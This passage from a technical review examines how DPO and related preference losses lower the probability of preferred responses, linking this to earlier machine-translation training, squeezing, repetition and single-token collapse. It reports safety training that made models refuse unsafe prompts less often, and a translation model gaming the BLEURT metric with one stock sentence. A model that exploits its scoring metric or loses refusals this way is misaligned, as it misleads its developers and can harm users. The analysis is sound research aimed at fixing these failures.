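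| | Start | All logged translations certain | Only the best one left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the three translations | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.01, 0, 0 |
| Simple objective | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.003 |
| Reweighted objective | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.90 |

The simple objective increases whenever the system gives more probability to a logged translation with a positive reward. A system reaches the maximum by giving every logged translation a probability of 1, including one that scored 0.2, even if better translations of that sentence exist.

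Reweighting removes this problem, because extra probability on a poor translation now takes weight away from the good ones. But a weighted average can't exceed its highest value, here 0.9, and it reaches that value once every lower-scoring translation has a probability of 0. That includes the translation that scored 0.8, even though it is a good one and the only one in the log for its sentence. The best translation's probability only has to stay above 0, so it can then fall from 0.5 to 0.01 without lowering the average.

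The reweighted objective has the same weakness as MRT, since multiplying all the logged probabilities by the same number doesn't change its value. But it compares translations of different sentences, whereas MRT compares translations of the same sentence.

Lawrence and colleagues note that stopping training early can keep a system away from this maximum. But nothing controls where the freed probability goes. If it goes to translations with lower rewards than the logged ones, the new system would be "worse than the logging system".

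Eight years later, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, proved a very similar result for DPO. If a model minimizes the DPO loss, it still does after the probabilities of all the responses in the data for a given prompt are scaled down by the same factor and the freed probability is redistributed in any way among other responses. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) adds that if a good response is missing from the data, nothing in the loss moves the model toward it.

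### A reward estimate for the missing translations

The same group had already tried a remedy in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging* (Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler, 2017). They trained a small regression model on the log to predict a translation's BLEU score from its features, then added the predicted rewards of the system's possible translations to the objective, each weighted by the translation's probability. For logged translations, the objective also includes the difference between the actual and predicted rewards, which corrects the prediction's error. A translation missing from the log can then gain probability if its predicted reward is high and lose probability if it is low.

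They tested this by adapting a German-English system to TED talks and a French-English system to news. They used sentence-level BLEU in place of ratings from real users. The table gives BLEU on the test sets.

| | TED talks | News |
|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | 22.76 | 25.27 |
| Reweighted objective | +0.67 | +0.94 |
| Reweighted, with reward estimate | +1.41 | +1.05 |
| The same, with the estimate rescaled to reduce variance | +2.02 | +1.13 |
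| Tuned on reference translations | +2.82 | +2.81 |

The reward estimate tripled the gain on TED talks but added very little on news. It helped even though it was crude, with an average error of 15 BLEU points on individual TED sentences. The systems were linear, with 12 to 14 weights, and Lawrence and colleagues left open whether the method would work for neural ones. We also can't tell from the BLEU gains how much of the improvement came from preventing the degenerate solutions.

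The reward estimate serves the same purpose as the reward model in reinforcement learning from human feedback. DPO drops the reward model, so it lacks the component that translation researchers had added to deal with freed probability.

### One prompt and one token

Researchers had previously blamed displacement on factors such as limited model capacity, the interaction of many training examples, long responses, and the supervised fine-tuning that precedes DPO. To see how much of this was necessary, Razin and colleagues ran DPO on a single randomly chosen prompt with one-token responses, after fine-tuning the model on the preferred tokens for one pass through the data. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. The table shows the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

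| Model | Preferred and dispreferred token | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other forms of "Yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | another form of "No"; "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | other forms of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | other forms of "No"; "yes", "Yeah" |
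| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other forms of "Sure"; "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

In Llama-3-8B, "Yes" lost nearly all its probability, but most of it went to the same word in lower case or with a space in front, which is harmless. The shift is dangerous when the preferred and dispreferred tokens mean nearly the same thing. For example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made "Yes" more likely. The preferred output's probability also fell in models that had not been fine-tuned first, and with IPO, a different preference loss.

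"Yes" can gain probability because of how the model's last step works. The model turns the text so far into a vector h, the hidden state. Each token z has its own vector W_z, and its score is the dot product W_z · h. To get probabilities, the model exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results. For a pair of one-token responses, a DPO update moves h in the direction W₊ − W₋, the preferred token's vector minus the dispreferred token's.

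Suppose there are only two numbers, the first standing roughly for agreement and the second for emphasis. "No" is (−2, 0), "Never" is (−3, 1) and "Yes" is (2, 0). The direction of the update is then (1, −1). If h starts at (−1, −2) and the token lists stay fixed, training goes as follows:

| Distance moved | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "No" (preferred) | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
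| Probability of "Never" (dispreferred) | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Probability of "Yes" | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| DPO loss with β = 1 | 0.693 | 0.313 | 0.127 | 0.018 |

Subtracting "Never" from "No" cancels most of the negative meaning they share. Because "Never" is the more negative of the two, what remains points toward agreement. The loss falls throughout training, and the probability of "No" rises at first, as intended. This early rise may be why Kim and colleagues saw no displacement when they took one gradient step on one pair. They did see displacement when they took the step on a whole batch, where the update for one pair can lower the probability of the preferred response in a similar pair.

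### Hidden states and the CHES score

With longer responses, the model has a hidden state at every position, and these matter as well. Razin and colleagues summarize them in the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. If H₊ is the sum of the hidden states over all positions of the preferred response, and H₋ is the same for the dispreferred one, then

CHES = H₊ · H₋ − H₊ · H₊

A higher score means the responses are more similar, and the theory predicts a larger fall. For instance, if H₊ is (3, 1), a dispreferred response with H₋ = (3, 2) gives a score of 11 − 10 = 1, while one with H₋ = (−1, 2) gives −1 − 10 = −11. The formula simplifies the full theorem, which multiplies each pair of positions by its own coefficient. Razin and colleagues set all the coefficients to 1 after finding that most were positive in practice.

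They tested the score on UltraFeedback, a common preference dataset. For each model, they ranked the pairs by CHES, took groups of 512 pairs at five points in the ranking and ran DPO on each group separately. For all three models, the probability of the preferred responses fell more in groups with higher scores, in exactly the order predicted. In the group with the lowest scores, it rose. Two simpler measures, the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other and the similarity of the final hidden states alone, failed the same test. Two responses can therefore be worded differently and still cause displacement.

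CHES depends on length. Nearly all the dot products between hidden states in these models are positive, so a long dispreferred response adds many positive terms and tends to get a high score. Razin and colleagues therefore used a length-normalized version to filter training data.

### Gradient entanglement

CHES has the same shape as a more general condition. Let g₊ and g₋ be the gradients of log p(y⁺ | x) and log p(y⁻ | x), the directions in parameter space that raise each of them fastest. DPO moves the parameters along g₊ − g₋. For a small step, the change in the preferred response's log-probability is then proportional to

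g₊ · (g₊ − g₋) = ‖g₊‖² − g₊ · g₋

where ‖g₊‖ is the length of g₊. The preferred response falls if g₊ · g₋ is larger than ‖g₊‖². *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) names this coupling gradient entanglement and traces it to the margin itself. The dispreferred response can also rise, if g₊ · g₋ is larger than ‖g₋‖². When the dispreferred response is unsafe, that is the more worrying of the two. Both can't happen at once in the same pair, because a dot product never exceeds the product of the two lengths.

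For the preferred response's probability to fall, the two gradients must point in similar directions, and the dispreferred response's gradient, g₋, must be longer than the preferred response's, g₊. If g₊ has length 1, g₋ has length 2, and the cosine between them is 0.6, their dot product is 1.2. This exceeds the squared length of g₊, which is 1, so the preferred response's probability falls. Gradients tend to be longer for responses to which the model assigns low probability, so pushing down the dispreferred response's probability can help meet this condition.

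Real preference data often makes the gradients similar. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found an UltraFeedback pair in which both responses are the single word "Female," and another in which the responses differ only in whether they call Dan the protagonist. When they computed g₊ · g₋ for a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback's test set, it was positive for 71.4% of pairs. A positive dot product is not enough to lower the preferred response's probability, since it must also exceed ‖g₊‖². But they did find that average log-probabilities fell on both training and test data.

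### When the model stops refusing

The most serious result in Razin and colleagues' paper concerns safety training. They took unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark and had each model write two responses to each. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. They marked refusals as preferred over non-refusals, and used a reward model to choose when both responses had the same label. The dataset was meant to make the model refuse more often.

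After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on test prompts. For over 70% of the prompts, both of the model's responses were refusals, so most of the training was to prefer one refusal to another. As with "No" and "Never", both responses became less likely and answers of the opposite kind became more likely.

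Breaking ties at random instead of with the reward model gave similar results, so higher reward scores for more helpful refusals probably don't explain why the models learned to comply. Keeping only the pairs with the lowest CHES scores prevented the drop, which supports the explanation that similarity between the paired responses causes it.

The pairs in this experiment were on-policy at the start of training, as Rafailov and colleagues recommend. On-policy pairs don't prevent displacement and may worsen it, because a model that already refuses most unsafe prompts will often write two refusals. Ordinary preference datasets contain a much wider mix of prompts, and Razin and colleagues think displacement is often benign there, given how well DPO has worked in practice.

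### Why models often improve all the same

It seems odd that DPO helps at all if it makes preferred responses less likely. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) measured how the fall is spread over a response's tokens. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback with DPO and found that most tokens' log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5 in either direction, but the token that fell furthest in each response typically dropped by about 10. A few such tokens account for much of the fall.

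The size of a fall in log-probability is a poor guide to its harm. Suppose a response has 200 tokens, of which 199 each gain 0.03 in log-probability and one loses 10. The log-probability of the whole response falls by about 4, though almost every token became more likely. If the outlier's probability started at 1%, its fall frees only that 1% for other tokens at one position, and the model will write much as it did before. The probability of Llama-3-8B's "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, a smaller drop of 3.5 in log-probability, but one that changes what the model writes nearly every time.

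Im and colleagues' results are consistent with this. DPO raised the same Llama model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 18.8% to 21.7% despite the displacement, but the model's average score on seven reasoning and knowledge benchmarks fell by 3.3 points.

Some fall may even be a mathematical necessity. *From r to Q* (2024) considers a reference model fine-tuned on the preferred responses until it reproduces their distribution. Averaged over those responses, the change in log-probability since the start of DPO is then

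E[log p(y | x) − log p_ref(y | x)] = −KL(p_ref ‖ p)

which can't be positive. If the preferred responses to a prompt are two texts that each occur half the time, and training moves their probabilities from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7 and 0.3, the average log-probability falls by 0.09, even if the first text really is better. This gives the direction of the change but puts no limit on its size, so it can't tell a harmless fall from a catastrophic one. In the experiments behind the argument, models that skipped the fine-tuning step showed no clear trend. Razin and colleagues' one-prompt runs show that the fall can happen without that step too.

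More probable responses are not always better. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020), crowdworkers' ratings of responses rose with log-probability up to a point and then declined. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports similar findings for DPO, where making the training responses more likely doesn't necessarily improve a model and may make it worse.

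### Losses that resist displacement

Work published in 2026 tries to say which losses avoid the fall. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, write the update of any preference loss as a · g₊ − b · g₋, where a and b are the weights that the loss gives to the two responses. When the cosine c between the gradients is positive, the preferred response holds steady or rises and the dispreferred one holds steady or falls as long as

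c · ‖g₋‖ / ‖g₊‖ ≤ a / b ≤ (1/c) · ‖g₋‖ / ‖g₊‖

They call this range the disentanglement band. Below it, the probabilities of both responses fall, and above it, both rise. With gradient norms of 1 and 2 and a cosine of 0.6, the band runs from 1.2 to 3.3. DPO always has a/b = 1, which is below the band in this example. SimPO's ratio is the length of the dispreferred response divided by that of the preferred one, so whether it falls inside the band depends partly on the response lengths in the data.

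Yang and colleagues' method, DPO-Shift, multiplies the dispreferred response's term by a number below 1, which raises the ratio. They show that this makes the preferred response more likely than under DPO but usually shrinks the margin, so they recommend a number close to 1. Chen and colleagues instead measure the gradients during training and rescale the two weights to stay near the middle of the band.

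Rescaling raised DPO's average on six benchmarks from 24.3 to 36.4 for Mistral-7B. But the run without rescaling had clearly failed, scoring close to chance on two multiple-choice tests, while most other losses reached about 36 without rescaling. For Qwen2.5-7B, where DPO had trained normally, the gain was 0.5 points. The method seems to help more when training has failed than when it has gone well. The band keeps the preferred response from losing probability, but it doesn't determine which responses gain the probability that the dispreferred one loses.

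Im and colleagues address the unseen responses more directly. Their method, N-DPO, uses length-normalized probabilities and adds a penalty when the sum of the two responses' probabilities drifts from its starting value. If that sum stays the same, the total probability of all other responses should too. This is only approximately true, because length-normalized probabilities don't add up to 1 over all responses. Lawrence and colleagues scored the unseen outputs, whereas N-DPO tries to keep their total probability steady without scoring them. N-DPO beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 for all three models tested. For the Llama model, the length-controlled win rate rose from 21.7% to 25.0%, and a 3.3-point loss on the other benchmarks became a 3.0-point gain. Adding the penalty to SimPO gave mixed results.

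Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, start from the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Let t be a response's current probability divided by its probability under the reference model. They replace the KL penalty with a sum of p_ref · f(t) over all responses, where f can be any of a large family of functions, and the loss becomes

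L = −log σ( β · f′(t₊) − β · f′(t₋) )

where f′ is the slope of f. Choosing f(t) = t log t gives the KL penalty and ordinary DPO.

They prove that the same loss also follows from an objective whose penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. This penalty is smallest where f is at its minimum, which for t log t is t = 0.37. If some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward, the best solution cuts the probability of every response in the dataset to 37% of its original value or less. They therefore call f displacement-resistant if its minimum is at t = 1 or higher. They present this condition as necessary but not sufficient for preventing displacement.

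The condition distinguishes losses less well than it first appears to, because adding a multiple of t − 1 to f can move its minimum without changing the loss. The added term changes the slope of f by a constant, which cancels between the two responses. For example, t log t − t + 1 has its minimum at t = 1 and yields exactly the DPO loss. Something else must therefore explain why displacement is smaller under one loss than another.

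Their new loss, SquaredPO, uses f(t) = (log t)²/2, whose slope is (log t)/t. They compared it with DPO, using a β of 0.01 for both. With that β, DPO reaches a margin of 1 only when the two responses' log-ratios differ by 100. SquaredPO reaches the same margin when the dispreferred response's log-probability has fallen by just 3.4 and the preferred one's hasn't changed. Much of SquaredPO's resistance to lowering the preferred response's probability probably comes from how little the model has to move.

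Pipano and colleagues compared DPO with SquaredPO by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarize Reddit posts, with four passes through the data. Under DPO, 99.63% of the preferred responses that became less likely in the first pass kept falling in probability in each of the next three. Under SquaredPO, the figure was 4.21%, although preferred responses still lost some probability. DPO's win rate against the starting model fell from 51.8% after one pass to 34.7% after four. SquaredPO's stayed between 50.6% and 51.0%, so it avoided this decline but barely improved on the starting model.

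Displacement remains an open problem. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) still lists it as a critical issue for DPO and related methods, and links it to pairs of similar responses.

### How close the match is

Someone who knew the translation results in 2017 could have predicted both the fall in the preferred output's probability and the lack of control over where that probability goes. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) makes much the same two points about DPO's margin.

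Nothing in the translation work suggested that similar pairs would cause the most trouble, even though candidates from one beam often differ by only a word or two. This is probably because two nearly identical translations usually have nearly identical BLEU scores, so MRT gives such a pair little weight and PRO usually discards it. DPO, by contrast, initially gives a pair of near-identical refusals the same weight as a refusal paired with a harmful answer.

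Translation researchers also never described probability moving to outputs with the opposite meaning. A source sentence rules out most such outputs, whereas a chatbot can refuse or comply with the same prompt. But researchers might also have missed some reversals, because BLEU is bad at detecting them. In the earlier reference, "the committee will publish its report on Monday", inserting "not" after "will" reverses the meaning, but the result still scores 0.60. A correct translation that replaces "publish" with "release" scores only 0.50.

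It's also uncertain whether the two fields observed the same failure or two failures with the same symptom. Edunov and colleagues' problem began when they added the human reference, which the model had not generated and which probably differed from the other candidates. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, by contrast, pairs generated by the model itself caused displacement, while pairs collected from a range of other models did not. The human reference may still have had hidden states close to those of the candidates, since all translate the same sentence. Computing CHES scores for translation candidate sets, with and without the reference, would help settle this.

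## Concentration of probability, repetition and collapse

When preference training makes both responses in a pair less likely, the probability they lose has to go to other outputs. It often goes to whatever was already most likely, but sometimes it goes to a single token that the model would almost never have written before, and the model then writes little else.

The word "collapse" is used for several different results. *Peakiness* is a property of next-token probabilities. Researchers measure it by the probability of the most likely token, the total probability of the ten most likely tokens, or the entropy, −Σ p log p, which falls to 0 when one token is certain. A peaky model can be good, since a translation model should put nearly all its probability on "Monday" when translating "Montag". *Repetition* is a property of a single output, in which the same phrase keeps recurring. *Collapse*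 in the strict sense means that the model gives the same token or sentence almost regardless of the input. A collapsed model may write a fluent sentence with no repetition, and a model that loops on a few prompts may answer the rest normally.

### Sharpening without a signal

In the simplest model, each token has its own adjustable score, and a softmax, the exponentiating and dividing described earlier, turns the scores into probabilities. If training raises the log-probability of token i with a step of size a, the score of token i rises by a · (1 − pᵢ), and the score of every other token j falls by a · pⱼ.

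REINFORCE samples a token and scales the step by its reward. If every token earns the same reward, there is nothing to learn, and the average change in each score is exactly zero. Individual steps still tend to sharpen the distribution. With two tokens at 0.5 each and a = 0.5, whichever token is sampled rises to 0.62. With tokens at 0.9 and 0.1, a step has a 90% chance of raising the likelier token to 0.91 and a 10% chance of lowering it to 0.79. Translation training rarely returns to the same context more than a handful of times, so the less likely, flattening step often never happens.

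Choshen and colleagues simulated this with 10,000 next-token distributions taken from a real translation model. One step with a reward of 1 for every token lowered the average entropy from 2.9 to 2.85. They then tried an informative reward, which gave 2 for the correct token, 1 for the ten tokens that started out most likely, and 0 for the rest. Entropy fell from 3 to about 0.001 within 100,000 steps, so the model became almost deterministic, but it often settled on the wrong token. The correct token became the most likely only if it had started in second place. If it had started below fourth place, its probability barely rose even after a million steps. Training can reward only the tokens it samples, so the more likely tokens are rewarded repeatedly before an unlikely correct token is sampled.

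Choshen and colleagues trained a real German-English system with BLEU as the reward. Average entropy fell from 3.45 to 2.82, and BLEU rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they replaced the reward with a constant 1, BLEU reached 30.72. They also found that where the original model's first choice was wrong, the correct token ranked fourth or lower about half the time, which is too low, according to their simulations, for training to make it the first choice. They concluded that at least part of the gain might come from sharpening the distribution and have nothing to do with the reward.

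If that were generally true, feedback meant to teach a model preferences could do little more than raise the probability of outputs that were already likely. Kiegeland and Kreutzer therefore repeated the experiment in two settings, using one model already trained on the TED talks used for the reward and another trained on a general translation dataset that had to adapt to the talks. The table shows the second setting, with BLEU measured at a beam size of five. The middle column gives the relative increase in the average probability of the most likely token.

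| Training signal | Increase in top token's probability | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 115% | 20.35 |
| The model's own translations as targets | 99% | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward | 89% | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward, rescaled to run from −0.5 to 0.5 | 88% | 23.50 |
| BLEU reward minus its running average | 95% | 24.53 |
| MRT with five samples | 104% | 27.08 |
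| Fine-tuning on reference translations | 25% | 29.38 |

The constant reward sharpened the model most but didn't improve it. Lowering the learning rate tenfold gained only 0.09 points. Fine-tuning on references sharpened the model least and improved it most. Rescaling the reward added almost a point of BLEU with no extra sharpening, so the reward matters when the model has something new to learn. In the other setting, where the model had already trained on the same data, no reward-based method gained more than about 0.6 points. Kiegeland and Kreutzer suggest that this explains Choshen's earlier result, because that system also had little left to learn from its reward.

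They also dispute the claim that low-ranked tokens are stuck. Sampling at a higher temperature, which flattens the distribution that training draws from, moved more of the correct tokens out of the lowest rank. Subtracting the average reward also helped, because training can then lower the probability of bad tokens as well as raise that of good ones. But more exploration didn't always improve translation. When adapting to the talks, BLEU was 21.58 at a higher temperature and 23.82 at a lower one.

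This reply refutes the idea that sharpening explains the gains, although every method in the table did sharpen the model. It also complicates Choshen and colleagues' original finding that MRT causes only slight sharpening. That finding came from a simulation with separate scores for each token, whereas in the real network MRT sharpened the distribution more than plain REINFORCE did.

### When the score rewards one sentence

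The most dramatic collapse in translation came from a flawed metric, BLEURT, a neural network that compares a translation with a reference and predicts how a person would rate it. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used MRT to train translation models on BLEURT and several other metrics in six language directions.

Training an English-German model on BLEURT raised its BLEURT score by 15% and reduced its BLEU score to zero. The model translated 689 of the 3,003 test sentences as the same garbled German hotel review, which praises the location and the helpful staff, and another 386 as a version that differed by one capital letter. The review scored 0.87 on BLEURT when the reference was "123" and 0.90 when it was "a". The training data contained many hotel reviews, which probably made such a sentence easy for the model to find.

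BARTScore rates a translation by the probability another language model assigns to it. A German-English model trained on this score translated many test sentences as "Mallorca!" over and over. This model both collapsed and repeated itself, whereas the hotel review is a collapse with much less repetition.

Every run used the same loss, so the loss can't explain why only some failed. Training on COMET, another learned score, lowered the English-German model's BLEU by 15% but caused no collapse. Averaging BLEURT with COMET or with a word-matching score also prevented collapse. Yan and colleagues measured variety by the entropy of whole translated sentences. The collapsed model had 6.58 bits, equivalent to about 96 equally common sentences. With either combined score, the model had 11.55 bits, the maximum for 3,003 sentences. Mixing in a token-level loss also helped.

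In these experiments, MRT found outputs that score highly, as it was designed to do. Ordinary DPO is less exposed to this because it trains on fixed pairs, and no score rates new outputs during training. Online DPO with an automatic judge is much closer to the translation setup, so training could find the judge's equivalent of the hotel review, if there is one.

### Fewer stock sentences under MRT

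Sequence-level training can also make a model less likely to fall back on stock sentences. In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) trained German-English models on medical text and tested them on software manuals, laws, subtitles and the Koran. A line from the Koran telling the reader not to listen to those who deny the truth came out as "Do not drive or use machines."

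Translators call output a hallucination when it is at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. Bilingual evaluators judged 500 translations from each system. MRT with BLEU cut the share of hallucinations from 35% to 29% for one baseline and from 33% to 26% for another, which was trained with slightly softened targets. On medical text, only 1% to 2% of the baselines' translations were hallucinations.

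To find out why, Wang and Sennrich compared the probabilities of the correct translations with those of random medical sentences of the same length. After the first few tokens, the baseline gave both about the same probability per token, so it did not penalize a wrong sentence once it had started one. MRT made the model more certain at these later positions, and more so for the correct translation than for the random sentence. This is also sharpening, but it helped because the extra probability went to words that fit the source.

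MRT still reduced hallucinations with larger beams, though they became more common in every system. Increasing the beam size from 4 to 50 raised the share of hallucinations from 33% to 39% with the better baseline, and from 26% to 32% with MRT added.

### The squeezing effect

DPO training directly lowers the probability of the rejected response. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, showed that much of the probability this frees can move to the output that was already most likely. They called this the squeezing effect.

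The update rule is the one given above with a negative step. Pushing down token i lowers its score and raises the score of every other token j in proportion to pⱼ, so a token at 0.60 gets six times the boost of one at 0.10. After the softmax, the change in a token's probability depends on how much its score rises compared with the others. The table shows three possible updates to a four-token model, with a step size of 2.

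| Token | Start | Push A up | Push D down | Push A down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.003 | 0.06 |

Pushing down D frees less than 0.05 of probability, but A gains 0.19. Most of that gain comes from B and C, which the update was not meant to discourage. Pushing down A, by contrast, spreads its probability over all the others.

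Ren and Sutherland proved for this kind of model that the token that training pushes down always loses probability and that the most likely of the remaining tokens always gains. They found that the other tokens tend to lose more when the distribution is already peaky and the token pushed down is already unlikely. Preference data written by people or other models often contains such tokens.

DPO also pushes up the preferred response, and where both responses share the same preceding text, the two updates largely cancel. If B is the preferred token and D the dispreferred one, the terms involving pⱼ drop out, and only the scores of B and D change. This holds at the first token where the responses differ. After that, the preceding texts differ too, so the push on the dispreferred response may no longer be offset. The simple model can't predict how much squeezing remains after thousands of updates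 to shared parameters, so this needs experiments.

Ren and Sutherland used DPO to train Pythia and Qwen models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked the probability of many kinds of response, including paraphrases of both responses in the pair. Nearly all became less likely. To find where the probability had gone, they took the model's most likely token at every position in each preferred response. The log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. Supervised fine-tuning produced a smaller gain, from −130 to −90, on the responses it trained on. Longer fine-tuning before DPO, which concentrates the model's probability on fewer tokens, also made the probability of the other responses fall faster.

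*Gradient-Gated DPO* reports the same pattern for a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. DPO lowered the log-probability of preferred responses by 11.9 and that of dispreferred ones by 26.4, while that of the model's most likely tokens rose by 5.9. The paper weakens the gradient from a dispreferred response once its tokens have become unlikely. With this change, the log-probability of preferred responses rose by about 1.2, though the margin between preferred and dispreferred responses grew less than under standard DPO. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, also attributes the problem to "easy negatives", the dispreferred responses that the model already gives low probability. If these papers are right, the low learning rates that people found necessary for DPO may work partly by limiting squeezing, as Ren and Sutherland suggest.

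### From sharp distributions to repeated phrases

Ren and Sutherland suggest that squeezing may explain repetitive output, because a language model often assigns a high probability to repeating a phrase it has just written, and squeezing raises the probability of whatever is already likely.

A moderate amount of sharpening can turn an occasional repetition into a long loop. Suppose a model has started to repeat a five-token phrase, and each token has a probability of 0.8 given the loop so far. The chance of another full round is 0.8⁵, or 33%. If sharpening raises each token's probability to 0.95, the chance is 77%, and at 0.99 it is 95%. The expected number of further rounds rises from about 0.5 to 3.4 to 19.

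Squeezing can lead to repetition only if the likely tokens already form a loop. If a model's most likely continuation is a sensible sentence, sharpening makes it write that sentence more reliably. With greedy search, which always takes the top token, sharpening that preserves the order of the tokens doesn't change the output. So squeezing is a plausible cause of repetition in sampled text, but a rise in the probability of the most likely tokens is not itself evidence of repetition. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025), a thesis that extends the analysis to GRPO, gives two examples of degenerate output. They show that the problem occurs, but not how much of it squeezing causes.

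*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) suggests another cause. It reports that DPO could lead to "tail repetition", where the model keeps repeating itself at the end of an answer, or to answers that end abruptly. Meta attributed both to the special formatting tokens, including the one that marks the end of a response. These tokens appear in both the preferred and the dispreferred response, so the loss pushes their probability up and down at once. Meta therefore excluded them from the DPO loss. It also added a small likelihood term on the preferred responses, with a weight of 0.2, partly to preserve the formatting.

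The end marker is usually very likely after a finished answer, so lowering its probability is more like the case in the last column of the table above than like squeezing. The lost probability goes to other continuations. A model that doesn't stop after finishing its answer must generate more text, and repeating its last sentence is an easy continuation. If training instead makes the marker too likely, the answer ends early. Meta presents its explanation as a hypothesis and gives no figures for how often either problem occurred or how much the masking helped.

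DPO can also reduce repetition. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) describes language models that tended to loop on certain requests. The developers built about 7,000 pairs in which a clean response was preferred to a repetitive one, and DPO on these pairs made loops much less common in both a 7-billion- and a 29-billion-parameter model. Squeezing and the end-marker problem are dangerous because the loops they produce, unlike these, usually don't appear in any training pair.

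### Collapse onto a single token

*ECHO* (October 2026) is the most detailed study of outright collapse. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues trained models to rank lists of responses by their average log-probability per token, multiplied by a scale β. With two responses, their loss is SimPO's without the target lead, so it is also the sequence likelihood loss that Edunov and colleagues tried in translation, apart from the value of β.

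Their main dataset contains 5,383 driving situations, each with four responses ranked by how bad the physical consequences would be. After 504 training steps, Llama-2-7B ranked the best response first in 99.5% of held-out lists. But about 96% of the text samples it generated were degenerate, and almost all of them repeated "textt", a fragment that the original model had ranked far down its vocabulary. This token had gained 89% of the probability that other tokens lost.

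Li and colleagues repeated the training on 17 base-model lineages with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. Fourteen collapsed within six times the original training length, twelve of them to a single token. The other two, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-9B, cycled through forms of the words "collision" and "crash". Of the three that didn't collapse, two had trained for at most three times the original length. The third, Llama-3.2-3B, was the clear exception, with samples nearly as fluent as the base model's after six times the original length.

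A token's score is the dot product of its vector, W_z, with the hidden state h. In the collapsing models, training had added nearly the same vector b to the hidden state at every position, for every prompt and for good and bad responses alike. This adds W_z · b to the score of every token z at every position. If b lines up with the vector for "textt", "textt" becomes more likely everywhere, and all the tokens in the actual responses become less likely.

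A ranking loss depends only on differences between scores, so it barely changes when both scores fall by similar amounts. In four collapsing runs, such a shift, which the paper calls the common-mode offset, lowered the log-probabilities of both responses by 15 to 65 per token but changed the difference between them by only 0.2 to 2.7 on average.

To check that the offset causes the collapse and isn't merely a sign of it, Li and colleagues ran four tests:

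- They split each change in the hidden state into the offset and whatever was specific to that position. Adding only the offset to the base model put the runaway token on top at nearly every position. Adding only the rest rarely did.
- They subtracted the offset when computing the scores of dispreferred responses during training, so that the loss no longer gained anything by pointing it at one token. Llama-2 then didn't collapse.
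- They added the offset from a collapsed model to an untouched one. It produced the runaway token on every new prompt, while random vectors of the same length had no such effect. When they first removed the part of the offset that pointed at this token, the model collapsed onto a different one.
- They subtracted half of the offset's effect from a collapsed model as it generated text. The share of degenerate outputs on 60 prompts fell from 100% to 0%.

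This is strong evidence that the offset caused the collapse, at least in the Llama-2 runs, where most of the tests were done. The last test restored fluent text but not the answer format, which the collapsed model had never learned.

Collapse also has a threshold. The runaway tokens typically start 17 to 39 below the base model's most likely token in log-probability, and the offset has to close this gap before the output changes. In 510 snapshots taken during training, no token took over most positions before the offset's boost exceeded the typical gap. Exceeding it wasn't always enough, as Llama-3.2-3B shows. In most of the closely tracked runs, the runaway token was already among the eight tokens with the largest boost from the offset before it took over, in one case 1,200 steps earlier. Developers could watch for this during training, although so far the researchers have only checked for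 it in finished runs.

**Why DPO held up.** All the losses that Li and colleagues tested built up an offset, but some pushed much harder than others. The researchers measured this by the per-token lead the preferred response needs before the loss nearly stops pushing. The table shows runs on UltraFeedback pairs, starting from Llama-2-7B except in the two rows marked "fine-tuned", which start from the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B released with SimPO. "Wins" is the share of prompts on which a reward model preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

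| Loss | Training length | Lead demanded per token | Degenerate samples | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking, β = 0.12 | 1× | 42 | 99% | 25% |
| The same with a reference model | 1× | 42 | 99% | 26% |
| SimPO | 1× | 2.4 | 0.7% | 7% |
| SimPO, all parameters trained | 3× | 2.4 | 80% | 7% |
| SimPO, fine-tuned | 1× | 3.0 | 1.3% | 63% |
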